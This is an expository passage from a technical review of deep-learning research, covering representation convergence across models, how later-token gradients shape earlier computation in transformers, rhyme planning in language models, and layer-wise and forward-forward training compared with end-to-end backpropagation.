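*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this comparison confuses the difference between local and global structure with the difference between relations and distances. The paper compares minimum spanning trees, which connect all the inputs using the shortest total length of links. The overlap between trees generally rose with model capacity too, so the paper concludes that relations also converge globally, while exact distances converge much less.

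However, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, found that about 88 per cent of the shared links join an input to its nearest neighbour, so tree overlap mostly reflects neighbour overlap. They also question the evidence against global convergence. In one family of language models, correcting the best-matching score changed a CKA trend from 0.68 to −0.85, but the trend kept its sign when they compared fixed layers using the original study's preprocessing. It is therefore still unclear whether the overall geometry converges.

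*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke and colleagues, 2026) found that neighbour overlap collapses on larger test sets if *k*, the number of neighbours compared, stays the same. Shi and colleagues attribute this at least partly to a change of scale, because ten neighbours are the closest 1 per cent of a thousand inputs but the closest 0.001 per cent of a million.

### Shared data or shared gradients

All the networks in these comparisons learned by backpropagation, so the comparisons can't show whether gradients cause the similarity. Ziyin and colleagues offer a theoretical argument that they do. They proved that, at the minimum of the entropic loss without weight decay, any hidden layer of one deep linear network matches any hidden layer of another up to rotation and overall scale. This holds even when the networks receive differently transformed versions of the data. In their experiment, two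 six-layer networks trained on differently transformed digits became almost perfectly aligned.

Ziyin and colleagues also showed that weight decay alone does not produce this universal match. Shi and colleagues proved that weight decay does make separate runs agree in a linear autoencoder, a network that reproduces its input through a hidden layer. The two results are compatible because Shi and colleagues compare runs on the same data, while Ziyin and colleagues allow the data to differ. Without weight decay or noise, random starting weights leave permanent differences in the autoencoder's geometry, however much data it sees. Some of Shi and colleagues' results on networks that did not meet their theorems' assumptions contradicted their predictions.

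The clearest evidence about shared data comes from Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), whose paper *Convergent Evolution* studied how language models represent the numbers from 0 to 999. The representations contain patterns that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. Fu and colleagues found the same periods in transformers, other language models, older word embeddings, and even a count of how often each number appears in the training text, which involves no learning.

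These patterns don't guarantee that a system separates numbers in a usable way. Fu and colleagues trained linear probes to read a number's last digit from its representation. The table gives the probes' scores, where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, for systems built from the same 10 billion tokens.

| System | Last-digit score |
|---|---|
| Transformer, Muon optimiser | 85 |
| Transformer, AdamW optimiser | 72 |
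| word2vec, an older word-embedding method | 29 |
| PPMI, based on counts of words that occur together | 27 |
| LSTM, an older recurrent network | about 0 |
| Frequency of each number | about 0 |

The counts behind PPMI recover part of the structure without backpropagation. The LSTM, trained on the same text by backpropagation, recovers almost none. Adding residual connections largely fixed this, so the LSTM's failure was due to its architecture. When Fu and colleagues replaced every number in the text with a random one, keeping how often each number appeared overall, the transformer kept the periodic patterns but its score fell to chance.

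Fu and colleagues also trained transformers only on addition. When each number up to 999 was a single token, the representations varied with the optimiser and the random seed. When numbers had up to nine digits and were split into three-digit tokens, both optimisers produced the same periodic structure, and probes were nearly perfect. Splitting the numbers forces the network to compute each output token as a sum modulo 1,000. All these networks learned by backpropagation, so the constraints of the task explain why the representations converged only when the numbers were split.

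## How later tokens shape earlier computation in language models

A transformer predicts the next token at every position in a text, and each prediction has its own loss. This loss is usually the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. Training lowers the average of these losses.

The prediction at a position can use earlier tokens but not later ones. Attention at position 5, for example, reads a key and a value from position 3. The key helps determine how much position 5 draws on position 3, and the value is the information position 5 receives. The model computes both from the hidden state at position 3, which is that token's residual stream at a given layer. In the backward pass, the gradient of the loss at position 5 flows through the key and value to the hidden state at position 3, and then to the weights that produced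 it. The loss at a later position therefore changes how the model learns to process earlier tokens.

### The gradient as a double sum

A transformer uses the same weights at every position. To separate their effects, write θᵢ for the copy of the weights at position *i* and ℓⱼ for the loss at position *j*. Apart from the averaging, the gradient is

∇L = Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂ℓⱼ/∂θᵢ, with j ≥ i

The diagonal terms (j = i) link a computation to its own next-token prediction, and the off-diagonal terms (j > i) link it to a later loss. A text with 64 predictions has 64 diagonal terms and 2,016 off-diagonal ones.

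In a simple example, a model has a single weight *w* and two positions. Position 1 has the input 1 and predicts *w*. Position 2 has the input 2 and adds position 1's output to its own 2*w*, so it predicts 3*w*. The targets are 1 and 5, and the losses are ½(w − 1)² and ½(3w − 5)². At w = 1 the first prediction is correct, so the first loss has zero gradient. The second loss has a gradient of −4 through position 2's copy of the weight and −2 through position 1's copy. The −2 is the off-diagonal term, and it pushes the weight at position 1 upwards even though the prediction there is already correct.

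### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

Probes can predict tokens several positions ahead from a single hidden state, with some success. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) tests two explanations. The first, pre-caching, is that the model prepares for a later prediction by computing features that are useless for the current one. The second, breadcrumbs, is that the features that best serve the current prediction also happen to be useful later.

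The test was myopic training, which removes the off-diagonal terms. Later positions still read from earlier ones in the forward pass, but no gradient from a later loss reaches an earlier hidden state. The myopia gap is the difference between the lowest loss a myopic solution can reach and the lowest loss possible. In the two-position example, ordinary training ends at w = 1.6 with a total loss of 0.200. Myopic training drops the −2 gradient term and its equivalents at later training steps, and ends at about w = 1.571 with a loss of 0.204, so the myopia gap is 0.004.

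Wu and colleagues proved that gradient descent without the off-diagonal terms converges to a myopic solution if the loss is strongly convex (bowl-shaped) and depends more on the current copy of the weights than on the past ones. Transformers don't have convex losses, so the theorem doesn't guarantee this result for them.

### A task that requires preparation

To check that transformers can learn to pre-cache at all, Wu and colleagues built a task in which preparation pays. Each position *n* receives a random number xₙ and a switch zₙ, which is on with probability *p*. If the switch is off, the correct output is simply xₙ. If it is on, the output is

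sin(10xₙ₋₁) + sin(10xₙ₋₂) + … + sin(10xₙ₋₁₀)

A two-layer transformer can solve this by pre-caching:

1. At every position, the first layer computes sin(10xₙ), which is of no use for the output there.
2. When the switch is on, the second layer reads the ten previous sines and adds them up.

Without pre-caching, the second layer has to read ten raw numbers and compute all ten sines itself, which is much harder for a layer of the same size. The table gives the loss divided by *p*, which is 1.26 for a model that always outputs zero.

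| Probability that the switch is on | Myopic training | Ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.26 | 0.0074 |
| 0.3 | 1.03 | 0.0030 |
| 0.1 | 0.97 | 0.016 |
| 0.01 | 1.10 | 0.096 |

Linear probes detected sin(10xₙ) in the ordinary models after the first layer, but not the sines for earlier positions, which appeared only after the second layer. The probes could not have computed the sine themselves, because xₙ has almost no linear correlation with sin(10xₙ). At p = 0.01, the ordinary model computes the sines even though about 90 per cent of them are never needed.

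### Multiplication and ordinary text

Preparing for later tokens also helps models multiply. Wu and colleagues trained models with the GPT-2 architecture to multiply numbers of up to eight digits. Ordinary and myopic models were both almost perfect on numbers of up to three digits. When multiplying four-digit numbers by eight-digit ones, the ordinary model got 99 per cent right and the myopic model 26 per cent.

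In another experiment, Wu and colleagues padded numbers of at most five digits with zeros to a length of either five or ten. The extra zeros carry no information but give the model more positions at which to compute. With the longer padding, the ordinary model improved, reaching 99 per cent on pairs of five-digit numbers, while the myopic model fell from 39 to 5 per cent. Predicting another zero requires no arithmetic, so the myopic model's loss did not train it to use those positions, and the longer input probably made the relevant digits harder to find.

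The gap was much smaller on ordinary text. Wu and colleagues trained the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 architecture from scratch on 4.6 million passages of 64 tokens. The cross-entropy loss was 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training, a gap of 0.12. The loss was 5.33 for a model that could not read earlier positions at all, so the myopic model kept about 94 per cent of the benefit of context. It did better than the ordinary model at the start of a passage, where there is little earlier text to use, but worse later on.

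They also measured how much computing for later tokens worsens the ordinary model's current predictions. They froze that model, used its hidden states for past tokens, and trained a second model only to predict the next token. The second model's loss was only 0.02 lower. In a larger model, Pythia-410M, the diagonal part of the gradient was larger than the off-diagonal part throughout training.

Breadcrumbs explained most of the results for small language models. But when Wu and colleagues repeated the comparison on Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion weights, the gap between ordinary and myopic training grew with size from 70 million weights upwards. They started from checkpoints that had already had ordinary training and continued with one method or the other, so the myopic models began with whatever pre-cached features the checkpoints contained. All the passages were again only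 64 tokens long, so the comparison does not cover preparation over longer distances.

### Features that spread through shared weights

Sharing weights across positions can also make a feature appear where it is useless, because a feature that lowers the loss at one position tends to appear at others. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) call this circuit sharing in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*. It needs no off-diagonal gradients, so it weakens Wu and colleagues' argument that myopic models might be easier to interpret because everything they compute would serve the next token.

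Rofin and colleagues split the gradient into three parts that sum exactly to it, based on a chosen hidden state. The direct part flows back through that state from its own next-token loss. The pre-cached part flows back through it from later losses, and the shared part bypasses it. For small models, they repeat the entire training run and add up how much each part moved a given feature towards its final form.

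They applied this analysis to a transformer that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Some squares don't affect which moves are legal next. Probes can still read their contents from the model, though less accurately than the contents of squares that do. The direct part had no measurable influence on how the model represented the squares that don't affect the next move. The pre-cached and shared parts both contributed, with 95 per cent confidence intervals of 0.55 to 3.05 and 2.93 to 9.91 on the same scale. Most of the model's information about these squares probably came from circuit sharing, so finding a feature that doesn't help predict the next move is weak evidence of pre-caching.

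Rofin and colleagues also trained tiny language models on children's stories and found a large myopia gap, with a loss of 3.29 for myopic training and 2.53 for ordinary training. That gap is six times the one in GPT-2, which is hard to reconcile with a gap that simply grows with model size. The data differed, and possibly the method too. Wu and colleagues let a later loss train the weights that turn earlier hidden states into keys and values, while Rofin and colleagues describe a version that stops the gradient after the keys and values, so a later loss can't train those weights either.

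The feature that depended on pre-caching was how far into the story a token stood. Syntax did not account for the difference, since probes for parts of speech and grammatical relations did about equally well on both kinds of model.

Retraining a large language model this way costs too much, so the researchers studied the finished version of Google's Gemma 2 2B. They removed one feature at a time and measured the ratio of the effect on later predictions to the effect on the next one. Features with unusually high or low ratios tended to involve code or other formal text. The researchers also trained linear maps to predict tokens up to five places ahead, and these maps relied less on features with a high ratio. This supports breadcrumbs as the explanation for why probes can predict later tokens. But the ratio describes the model only after training, and the gradients that first formed a feature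 may have been different.

### Two jobs for one hidden state

If pre-caching and prediction compete for the same hidden states, giving each its own states should help. *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (Monea, Godey and colleagues, 2026) tested this by adding a second step after every token. The first step processes the token and stores keys and values for later positions, and the second makes the prediction. Later positions can read each prediction step for only 64 tokens before the model discards it.

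They compared this design with a standard transformer and with two controls that had the same extra step. One control combined storage and prediction in the second step, and the other kept both steps in memory permanently. All the models in the table trained on 20 billion tokens.

| Design | Loss, 131 million weights | Loss, 1.68 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2.858 | 2.458 |
| Extra step, jobs combined | 2.829 | 2.410 |
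| Extra step, everything kept | 2.829 | 2.411 |
| Extra step, jobs separated | 2.810 | 2.390 |

Most of the advantage over the standard model comes from the extra computation. Monea and colleagues emphasise that this advantage grows with size, from 0.042 in their smallest model to 0.068 in their largest, but the gain over the combined design is about 0.02 at all five sizes, with no trend. Wu and colleagues found a similar figure, 0.02, when they freed GPT-2 from preparing for the future. Although the two experiments measure different things, both suggest that the competition is real but mild.

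As intended, the ratio of gradient from future losses to gradient from the current loss was higher at the separated design's token-processing step than at a standard transformer's positions, and lower at its prediction step. The design therefore keeps the off-diagonal terms, which myopic training removes, and gives them their own hidden states.

### Planning a rhyme

Other researchers look for signs that trained models prepare for later tokens. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) examined how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. It used circuit tracing, which approximates a model's computation with more interpretable features. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model began the second line.

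When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the features for "rabbit", the model tended to end the line with "habit" and wrote a different sentence leading up to it. When they injected "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 other poems, the new line ended with the injected word 70 per cent of the time. For the carrot couplet, the same intervention at any other token had no effect. They found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined, either because the model doesn't always plan or because their method missed some.

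*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets two conditions for planning. Forward planning requires an internal representation that causes the model to produce a particular word later. Backward planning requires that the same representation also shape the words in between so that the planned word fits. Being able to decode a future word isn't enough to show planning, because a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 has predictable later outputs without planning them.

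Hanna and Ameisen tested Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model has to choose "an" because "accountant" follows. Only the largest model chose "an" reliably. Setting its features for the planned word to zero made "an" less likely, and amplifying such features where models had failed made it more likely. In couplets, Hanna and Ameisen could redirect the larger models' rhymes about 40 per cent of the time, compared with a normal rhyming rate of about 60 per cent. But the words leading up to the new rhyme didn't suit it any better than the original words did, so they found forward planning but little backward planning, in which the planned rhyme shapes the words before it.

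In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) reached a more positive conclusion with 23 models of 1 to 32 billion weights, some of them from the same Qwen-3 family. They gave the model only the second line of each couplet, without its last word, and let the model complete it. In every model, the new word belonged to the original rhyme family more often than chance would predict. Some of this may reflect the topic, since a first line about the night makes a second line about light more likely. Maar and colleagues also altered the activity at the end of the first line without changing its words, and this too changed the words that led up to the rhyme. The two studies may disagree partly because they intervened differently. Hanna and Ameisen changed only the rhyme features that their search rule found, and the rule missed many, whereas Maar and colleagues added the average difference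 in activity between two rhyme families.

*Where's the Plan?* (2026) similarly distinguishes positions where a probe can decode the coming rhyme from those where swapping in another hidden state changes the rhyme.

### Which gradients could produce a plan

Planning in a trained model does not by itself show which gradient terms produced it. In the "accountant" task, diagonal terms are enough because the model must work out the noun to predict the next token, "an". Myopic training could therefore produce the same features.

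The "rabbit" feature at the line break is a better candidate for pre-caching, because the next token is "His", which the rhyme does little to predict. Still, a writer heading for a particular rhyme may begin the line differently, so the feature might help slightly with the next token too. Or the shared weights may produce rhyme features wherever a rhyming word has just appeared. Distinguishing these explanations would require training a model myopically on the same text and checking whether the feature still appears.

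During pretraining, each next token comes from the text regardless of what the model predicted, a practice called teacher forcing. The off-diagonal terms can therefore improve the hidden states that later positions read, but they cannot reward the model for choosing earlier words that make a rhyme easier. The pressure for backward planning, in which the model chooses words that lead up to a rhyme, comes from the diagonal terms, because human poets chose words this way and the model has to predict them. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs may create more pressure to plan, because the model then has to continue from its own mistakes.

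### Backpropagation through time

Recurrent networks depend on later losses even more heavily. They read a sequence one token at a time and update a fixed-size memory, mₜ₊₁ = f(mₜ, xₜ₊₁). Backpropagation through time treats the steps as the layers of one deep network with shared weights and runs the usual backward pass. A gradient from step 500 is multiplied by 499 Jacobians before it reaches step 1, so it can vanish or explode, whereas attention can connect the two positions in a single layer. Longer sequences also require more computation and memory, so programs often cut the backward pass off after a fixed number of steps. *Streaming Recurrent Memory* (2026) points out that a network can still learn longer dependencies even with a cut-off of one step, because its memory may happen to preserve older information, which is another example of breadcrumbs.

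Transformers that process a long sequence in segments similarly cut off the gradient to earlier segments if the keys and values stored from those segments are treated as constants. *dKV Forcing* (2026) restores the gradient's path by attaching zeros to each stored block. The zeros don't change the forward pass, but they route the gradient back to the segment that produced the block.

An older alternative, real-time recurrent learning, carries the derivative of the memory with respect to every weight forward through the sequence. It gives the same gradient without a backward pass through time, but *Generalizing E-prop to Deep Networks* (2025) notes that the computation per step grows with the fourth power of the number of hidden units. Doubling the units therefore multiplies the computation per step by 16.

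*Pretraining Recurrent Networks without Recurrence* (2026) avoids the long chain with a method called Supervised Memory Training. A transformer compresses the tokens so far into a memory from which a second transformer has to predict what follows. The recurrent network then learns only to turn one such memory and the next token into the next memory. The transformers thus learn what the memory should contain through attention, where the path between two tokens has a fixed length. The recurrent networks need a second phase of training because small errors accumulate once they run on their own memories. After that phase, they outperformed networks trained with backpropagation through time on all five synthetic tasks. They needed much less data to model handwritten digits pixel by pixel, where useful information may lie hundreds of steps back, but about the same amount for children's stories.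 The method failed on standard stacked versions of two common recurrent designs.

*Pretraining Recurrent Networks without Recurrence* describes an experiment in which credit travels without a long gradient path. The task was to recall an item from early in a sequence. The second transformer predicted only one output at a time, so no gradient from the answer reached the early memories directly. Training still succeeded when the recurrent network's error could also adjust the transformer that produced the memories. The paper infers that each update made one memory more useful for producing the next, so the information moved back one step per update. Credit would then take at least 100 updates to cross 100 steps, whereas backpropagation through time sends it back in a single pass.

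## What changes when layers are trained separately

Removing the global error signal is the most direct way to find out what it contributes. Researchers keep the architecture and data the same, stop gradients from passing between layers, and give each layer its own loss. Myopic training similarly blocks gradients between positions in a text.

Layer-wise training attaches an auxiliary classifier to each hidden layer, a small network that predicts the label from that layer's activity. Training on a batch of images then goes as follows:

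1. The first layer computes its activity, and its auxiliary classifier predicts the labels from it.
2. The program computes the loss of this prediction and runs a backward pass through the classifier and the first layer only.
3. It passes the first layer's activity to the second layer as if it were raw data, so no gradient can return through it.
4. The second layer and its classifier repeat these steps, and so on up to the last layer, whose prediction is the network's answer.

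Each layer still learns by backpropagation, but the gradient passes only through that layer and its own auxiliary classifier, so backward feature correction can't happen. After training, the program discards the auxiliary classifiers.

The layers can all learn on every batch, or they can learn one at a time, with each layer frozen before the next one starts. Many studies instead divide the network into blocks of several layers and let gradients flow within each block. Even studies of single layers usually treat a residual connection and the two or three layers it bypasses as one unit. Much of the interest in separate training is practical, because a machine that trains one block doesn't have to store the other blocks' activations or wait for their gradients.

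### A feature with no immediate use

Suppose a network has three inputs, x₁, x₂ and x₃, each +1 or −1. The label is x₂x₃, so it is +1 when x₂ and x₃ match. x₁ equals the label 75% of the time. The first layer has a single unit, h = ax₁ + bx₂ + cx₃, and the second layer can apply any function to h.

If h = x₂ + x₃, the second layer can get every label right, because h is 2 or −2 when x₂ and x₃ match and 0 when they don't. But a linear auxiliary classifier on the first layer can't use this sum, because neither x₂ nor x₃ correlates with the label. The local loss is therefore lowest when b and c are zero and h depends only on the hint. The second layer can then get no more than 75 per cent of labels right, however well it trains.

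A second unit can preserve this information. Suppose the two units compute x₁ + (x₂ + x₃) and x₁ − (x₂ + x₃). A classifier that adds them gets 2x₁, which works as well as x₁, while the next layer can subtract them to recover x₂ + x₃. The local loss constrains only the combination that the classifier uses, so a wider layer can carry more information that the classifier ignores. Weight decay would slowly remove that information.

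*End-to-End Training Induces Information Bottleneck through Layer-Role Differentiation* (Sakamoto and Sato, 2024) analyses a similar case. One class of points lies on a circle of radius 3, mostly to the right of the centre, and the other on a circle of radius 1, mostly to the left. Distance from the centre separates the classes perfectly, but a linear classifier can use only the left-right difference. With weight decay, the first layer's weights for the up-down direction shrink to zero, so later layers can no longer compute the distance.

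Real networks seem to lose information in this way too. In *Revisiting Locally Supervised Learning*, Wang, Ni and colleagues (2021) split a 32-layer residual network into equal blocks and trained it on CIFAR-10. The test error rose from 7.4 per cent with end-to-end training to 10.3 per cent with two blocks, 16.1 with four, 21.2 with eight and 24.6 with sixteen. To estimate how much label information each layer retained, they trained a new network to classify the images from that layer's activity. They also trained a decoder to reconstruct the images from the same activity.

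In the end-to-end network, label information stayed constant from layer to layer while information about the image gradually declined. In the locally trained networks, both dropped within the first few blocks.

Wang and colleagues' remedy adds a reconstruction term to each block's loss, so that the block has to keep image details that its own classifier doesn't need. With eight blocks, a larger auxiliary classifier alone reduced the error from 21.2 to 14.2 per cent, and the reconstruction term reduced it further to 11.4. A 101-layer network trained in two blocks reached 21.9 per cent error on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, compared with 22.0 for end-to-end training. Splitting a deep network once therefore adds little or no error if the local loss is good, though splitting it at every layer is a much harder test.

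### Depth and the roles of layers

Sakamoto and Sato trained the smallest units they could, which were single layers in VGG11 and single residual blocks in two deeper networks. The table shows the test accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a cross-entropy loss.

| Network | End-to-end | Layer-wise, one-layer classifiers | Layer-wise, two-layer classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG11 (11 layers) | 91.5% | 89.3% | 88.4% |
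| ResNet18 (18 layers) | 93.9% | 89.3% | 89.9% |
| ResNet50 (50 layers) | 94.7% | 89.9% | 90.4% |

Using deeper networks improved results by 3.2 points with end-to-end training and by 0.6 points with layer-wise training that used one-layer classifiers. Local losses that compare the representations of different images did better, reaching up to 92.5 per cent, but end-to-end training with the same kind of loss reached 96.3 per cent.

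Linear probe accuracy rises gradually through all the layers of the end-to-end ResNet50, but in the layer-wise network it rises steeply in the early layers and then stays flat. When Sakamoto and Sato kept the layers below the start of that plateau and retrained the rest end to end, accuracy rose from 89.9 to 90.8 per cent, compared with 94.8 for full end-to-end training. Most of the gap thus comes from the early layers, which have either discarded useful information or left it in a form that the later layers can't use.

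Sakamoto and Sato also tracked how strongly each layer's activity depends on the image and on the label. Their measure was the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, or HSIC. It starts, as CKA does, with a table of similarities between *m* examples for each of the two variables. After centring the tables, it multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the results:

HSIC = Σᵢⱼ K̃ᵢⱼ L̃ᵢⱼ / (m − 1)²

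If four images come from two classes, two from each, and their label similarity is 1 within a class and 0 between classes, the entries of the centred label table are ½ and −½. HSIC is 16 × ¼ / 9, or about 0.44, if a layer's activity has the same similarities, and zero if the layer gives all four images the same activity. Sakamoto and Sato used a normalised version and compared only changes over time within a layer, because their estimates from small batches were biased.

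In a ResNet18 trained layer by layer, the middle and final layers became less dependent on both the image and the label during training. In the end-to-end network, the middle layers changed in the same way, but the last layers stayed strongly dependent on the label and became slightly less dependent on the image. Sakamoto and Sato call this layer-role differentiation. Training every layer on the same kind of local loss does not encourage the layers to take on different roles. In a jointly trained network, a middle layer only has to be useful to the layers above it.

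The pattern did not appear under end-to-end training in a small vision transformer, in ResNet18 with two other losses, or in VGG11 without batch normalisation, which rescales activity using statistics from the whole batch. A global gradient is evidently not enough to produce this division of roles. The division may not be necessary for high accuracy either, since VGG11 without batch normalisation still beat the layer-wise version.

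Preserving information about the image isn't enough to improve accuracy. When Sakamoto and Sato rewarded each layer for staying dependent on the image, HSIC, a measure of that dependence, rose in every layer but accuracy did not improve. A layer that copies its input would preserve all the information without helping to classify the image. Wang and colleagues' reconstruction term did help, perhaps because they tuned its strength separately for early and late blocks.

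Sakamoto and Sato also trained a five-layer network on a single final loss using forward-mode derivatives, which require no backward pass. It reached only 26.8 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 59.2 per cent for layer-wise training, but its first layer did not show the decline in HSIC seen under layer-wise training. The decline therefore seems to come from the local loss rather than the absence of a backward pass.

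### Language models in blocks

In *Greedy Local Learning for Language Model Pretraining*, Moon, Zaheer and colleagues (2026) divided transformers with 125 million and 400 million weights into two or four blocks. Each block except the last had an auxiliary network that predicted the next token. The table shows how much higher the final loss was than with end-to-end training, which reached 2.771 for the smaller model and 2.418 for the larger one.

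| Auxiliary network | 125M, two blocks | 125M, four blocks | 400M, two blocks | 400M, four blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small feed-forward network | 0.046 | 0.132 | 0.041 | 0.112 |
| The same plus a transformer layer | 0.028 | 0.078 | 0.032 | 0.075 |

In the smaller model with four blocks, all the blocks had nearly the same loss throughout training. The first block, with three layers, did almost as well as the full stack of twelve. Sakamoto and Sato found the same plateau in image classifiers.

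When Moon and colleagues trained the first block to also predict the token after next, the gap for the larger four-block model fell from 0.075 to 0.062. When they did this for every block except the last, the gap rose to 0.086. This may be because features for predicting a more distant token help only if enough layers remain to use them.

Using a contrastive loss, in which the network has to pick out the true continuation from alternatives, increased the gap in a two-block model from 0.028 to 0.154. The network could satisfy this loss by recognising the document and the position in it, which is little help in predicting the next token.

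Each result comes from a single run, and the comparisons leave out the extra computation required by the auxiliary networks. With four blocks and transformer layers, these networks added 78 per cent to the training computation of the smaller model and 39 per cent to that of the larger one, but the larger model's peak memory per machine fell by almost half.

### Very wide layers

Mansur and Zylberberg (2026), in *Increasing Width Allows Greedy Layer-Wise Training to Rival End-to-End Backpropagation*, asked whether more units per layer can make up for the missing gradients. They trained convolutional networks with four or eight layers and no residual connections. The basic four-layer network has 32, 64, 128 and 256 channels, each of which detects one feature across the whole image. They multiplied the channel counts by factors from 0.25 to 32, or up to 16 for the eight-layer network.

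This was true single-layer training, one layer at a time, and it used no labels. The Barlow Twins loss compares two altered copies of each image, with different crops and colours. A small network called a projector turns each copy's activity into 256 numbers. If Cᵢⱼ is the correlation across the batch between number *i* for one copy and number *j* for the other, the loss is

Σᵢ (1 − Cᵢᵢ)² + λ Σᵢ≠ⱼ Cᵢⱼ²

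The first term makes each number agree between the two copies, and the second discourages different numbers from repeating the same information. In the four-layer network, each layer trained with its own projector for 250 passes through the data, while the end-to-end network trained for 1,000 passes. Mansur and Zylberberg chose the training settings to suit end-to-end training. To test a representation, they found the 200 training images most similar to each test image and used their most common label as the prediction.

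The table shows final accuracy on CIFAR-10 for the four-layer network, apparently from one run of each kind. The runs in the last column used a step size that shrank during training.

| Width | Layer by layer | End-to-end | End-to-end, shrinking steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 63.6% | 67.7% | 66.6% |
| 2× | 67.7% | 72.1% | 71.4% |
| 4× | 72.0% | 75.9% | 75.4% |
| 8× | 75.4% | 77.3% | 77.9% |
| 16× | 77.0% | 77.8% | 77.9% |
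| 32× | 78.3% | 75.4% | 77.1% |

Layer-wise training overtook end-to-end training at the greatest width in all three main runs. In the eight-layer network, going from the basic width to 16 times that width raised final accuracy by 12.0 points for layer-wise training and 0.07 points for end-to-end training. The two methods finished with almost the same accuracy, although end-to-end training's peak accuracy during training was still higher.

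The table also suggests that, up to 8× width, layer-wise training needs about twice the width of end-to-end training to make up for the missing gradients. It reaches 67.7 per cent at 2× width, the same accuracy end-to-end training reaches at 1×, and the match is almost as close for the next two doublings. Each doubling roughly quadruples the number of weights. Beyond 8×, the gap closes mainly because end-to-end accuracy levels off near 78 per cent. By then the networks are very large for their depth, with nearly 400 million convolution weights in the 32× version compared with about 390,000 in the basic one.

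End-to-end training still reached a lower Barlow Twins loss at 32×, as expected, so the reversal there does not mean that local training is better at lowering the loss. The loss uses no labels, and pushing it lower eventually made the features worse for classification. In one run, end-to-end accuracy peaked at 77.4 per cent after 260 passes and then declined to 75.4 per cent. Layer-wise training may do better partly because freezing the early layers protects their features from this decline.

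In single-run checks, layer-wise training also outperformed end-to-end training at the greatest widths on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. With SimCLR, another self-supervised loss, end-to-end training was still slightly ahead at 32× width, with 76.2 per cent against 75.9.

The constructed example suggests that width might help because extra units can retain information that the local loss ignores. Weight decay would have worked against this, but Mansur and Zylberberg did not use it. They did not measure how much information each layer retained, so the explanation is untested.

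### The forward-forward algorithm

Hinton's forward-forward algorithm of 2022 does without auxiliary classifiers. It turns classification into a yes-or-no question for every layer:

1. The program makes a positive example by adding the correct label to an image, for instance as a few marked pixels, and a negative example by adding a wrong label.
2. Each layer computes its goodness G, the sum of its squared activities.
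3. The program adjusts the layer's weights to raise the goodness of positive examples above a threshold θ and lower that of negative ones below it.
4. It rescales the layer's activity to a fixed length before passing it on.
5. To classify a new image, it tries every possible label and chooses the one with the highest total goodness.

With G⁺ for the positive example, G⁻ for the negative one and σ for the S-shaped logistic curve, each layer's loss is

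−log σ(G⁺ − θ) − log σ(θ − G⁻)

The fourth step rescales a layer's activities to length 1, which keeps later layers from reusing its goodness. Activities of 2 and 1, for example, have a goodness of 5 but become 0.89 and 0.45, as does any other pair in the same ratio. Sakamoto and Sato hoped that this would make layers take on different roles, but in their tests accuracy fell as they added layers. Their small convolutional network scored 9.4 per cent on CIFAR-10, no better than guessing, because convolution easily loses the information in the label pixels. With a better way of supplying the label, it reached 48.7 per cent.

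In *The Price of Locality*, Wu, Liu and Chen (2026) propose two reasons why forward-forward falls behind backpropagation. One is that the layers train simultaneously, so each layer's input keeps changing as the layers below it learn. They prove that a single layer converges quickly near its starting weights, but their bound for many layers includes an error that doesn't vanish. An upper bound doesn't prove that this error exists, but in a toy network the error did fall quickly and then plateau.

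The other reason is a loss of diversity, which they measure by effective rank. For a matrix with eigenvalues λᵢ it is

(Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

Wu and colleagues argue that representations of different images become more alike with depth, so the forward-forward error signals point in nearly the same direction for every image. They say backpropagation avoids this because two images with different labels need different corrections at the output, and the backward pass carries that difference to earlier layers. They compare the two methods by effective rank, which is 4 for four equal eigenvalues and 1.6 for eigenvalues of 10, 1, 1 and 1. When they subtract 1 from each layer's effective rank and add up the results, the total grows with depth for backpropagation and stays below a constant for forward-forward.

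This result rests on strong assumptions. The proof of collapse assumes independent random weights, representations that are already nearly identical, and layers that shrink small differences on average. It therefore describes how collapse would compound but does not establish that forward-forward training causes it. The proof for backpropagation assumes that the Jacobian from a layer to the output is nearly the same for every image. Its guarantee also weakens quickly as the layers stretch the signal more. If together they can stretch it by up to 35 per cent, the proof guarantees that only 9 per cent of the output signal's effective rank is preserved.

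A useful experiment keeps the forward-forward loss fixed and varies how many layers gradients can pass through. It divides a 12-layer convolutional network into blocks and trains each block on its own goodness, using CIFAR-10.

| Layers per block | Best accuracy | Mean effective rank of error signals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.0% | 2.2 |
| 2 | 58.1% | 5.1 |
| 3 | 67.6% | 4.9 |
| 4 | 72.2% | 5.1 |
| 6 | 76.2% | 7.6 |
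| 12 | 78.7% | 8.0 |
| Backpropagation with a classification loss | 85.7% | 31.7 |

Training each layer separately gives accuracy 32.7 points lower than backpropagation. Training all twelve layers together with the same kind of loss recovers 25.7 of those points, so most of the gap comes from stopping gradients at each layer, and the rest probably comes from the goodness loss itself. This split is approximate because larger blocks also mean fewer separate losses and optimisers. The results only partly support the diversity account, since increasing the block size from two layers to four raises accuracy by 14 points but doesn't change effective rank.

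Wu and colleagues also evened out the singular values of every weight update in a three-layer network to increase diversity directly. Forward-forward accuracy rose from 47.4 to 57.7 per cent, still 21 points behind backpropagation with the same treatment. Low diversity is therefore only part of the problem.

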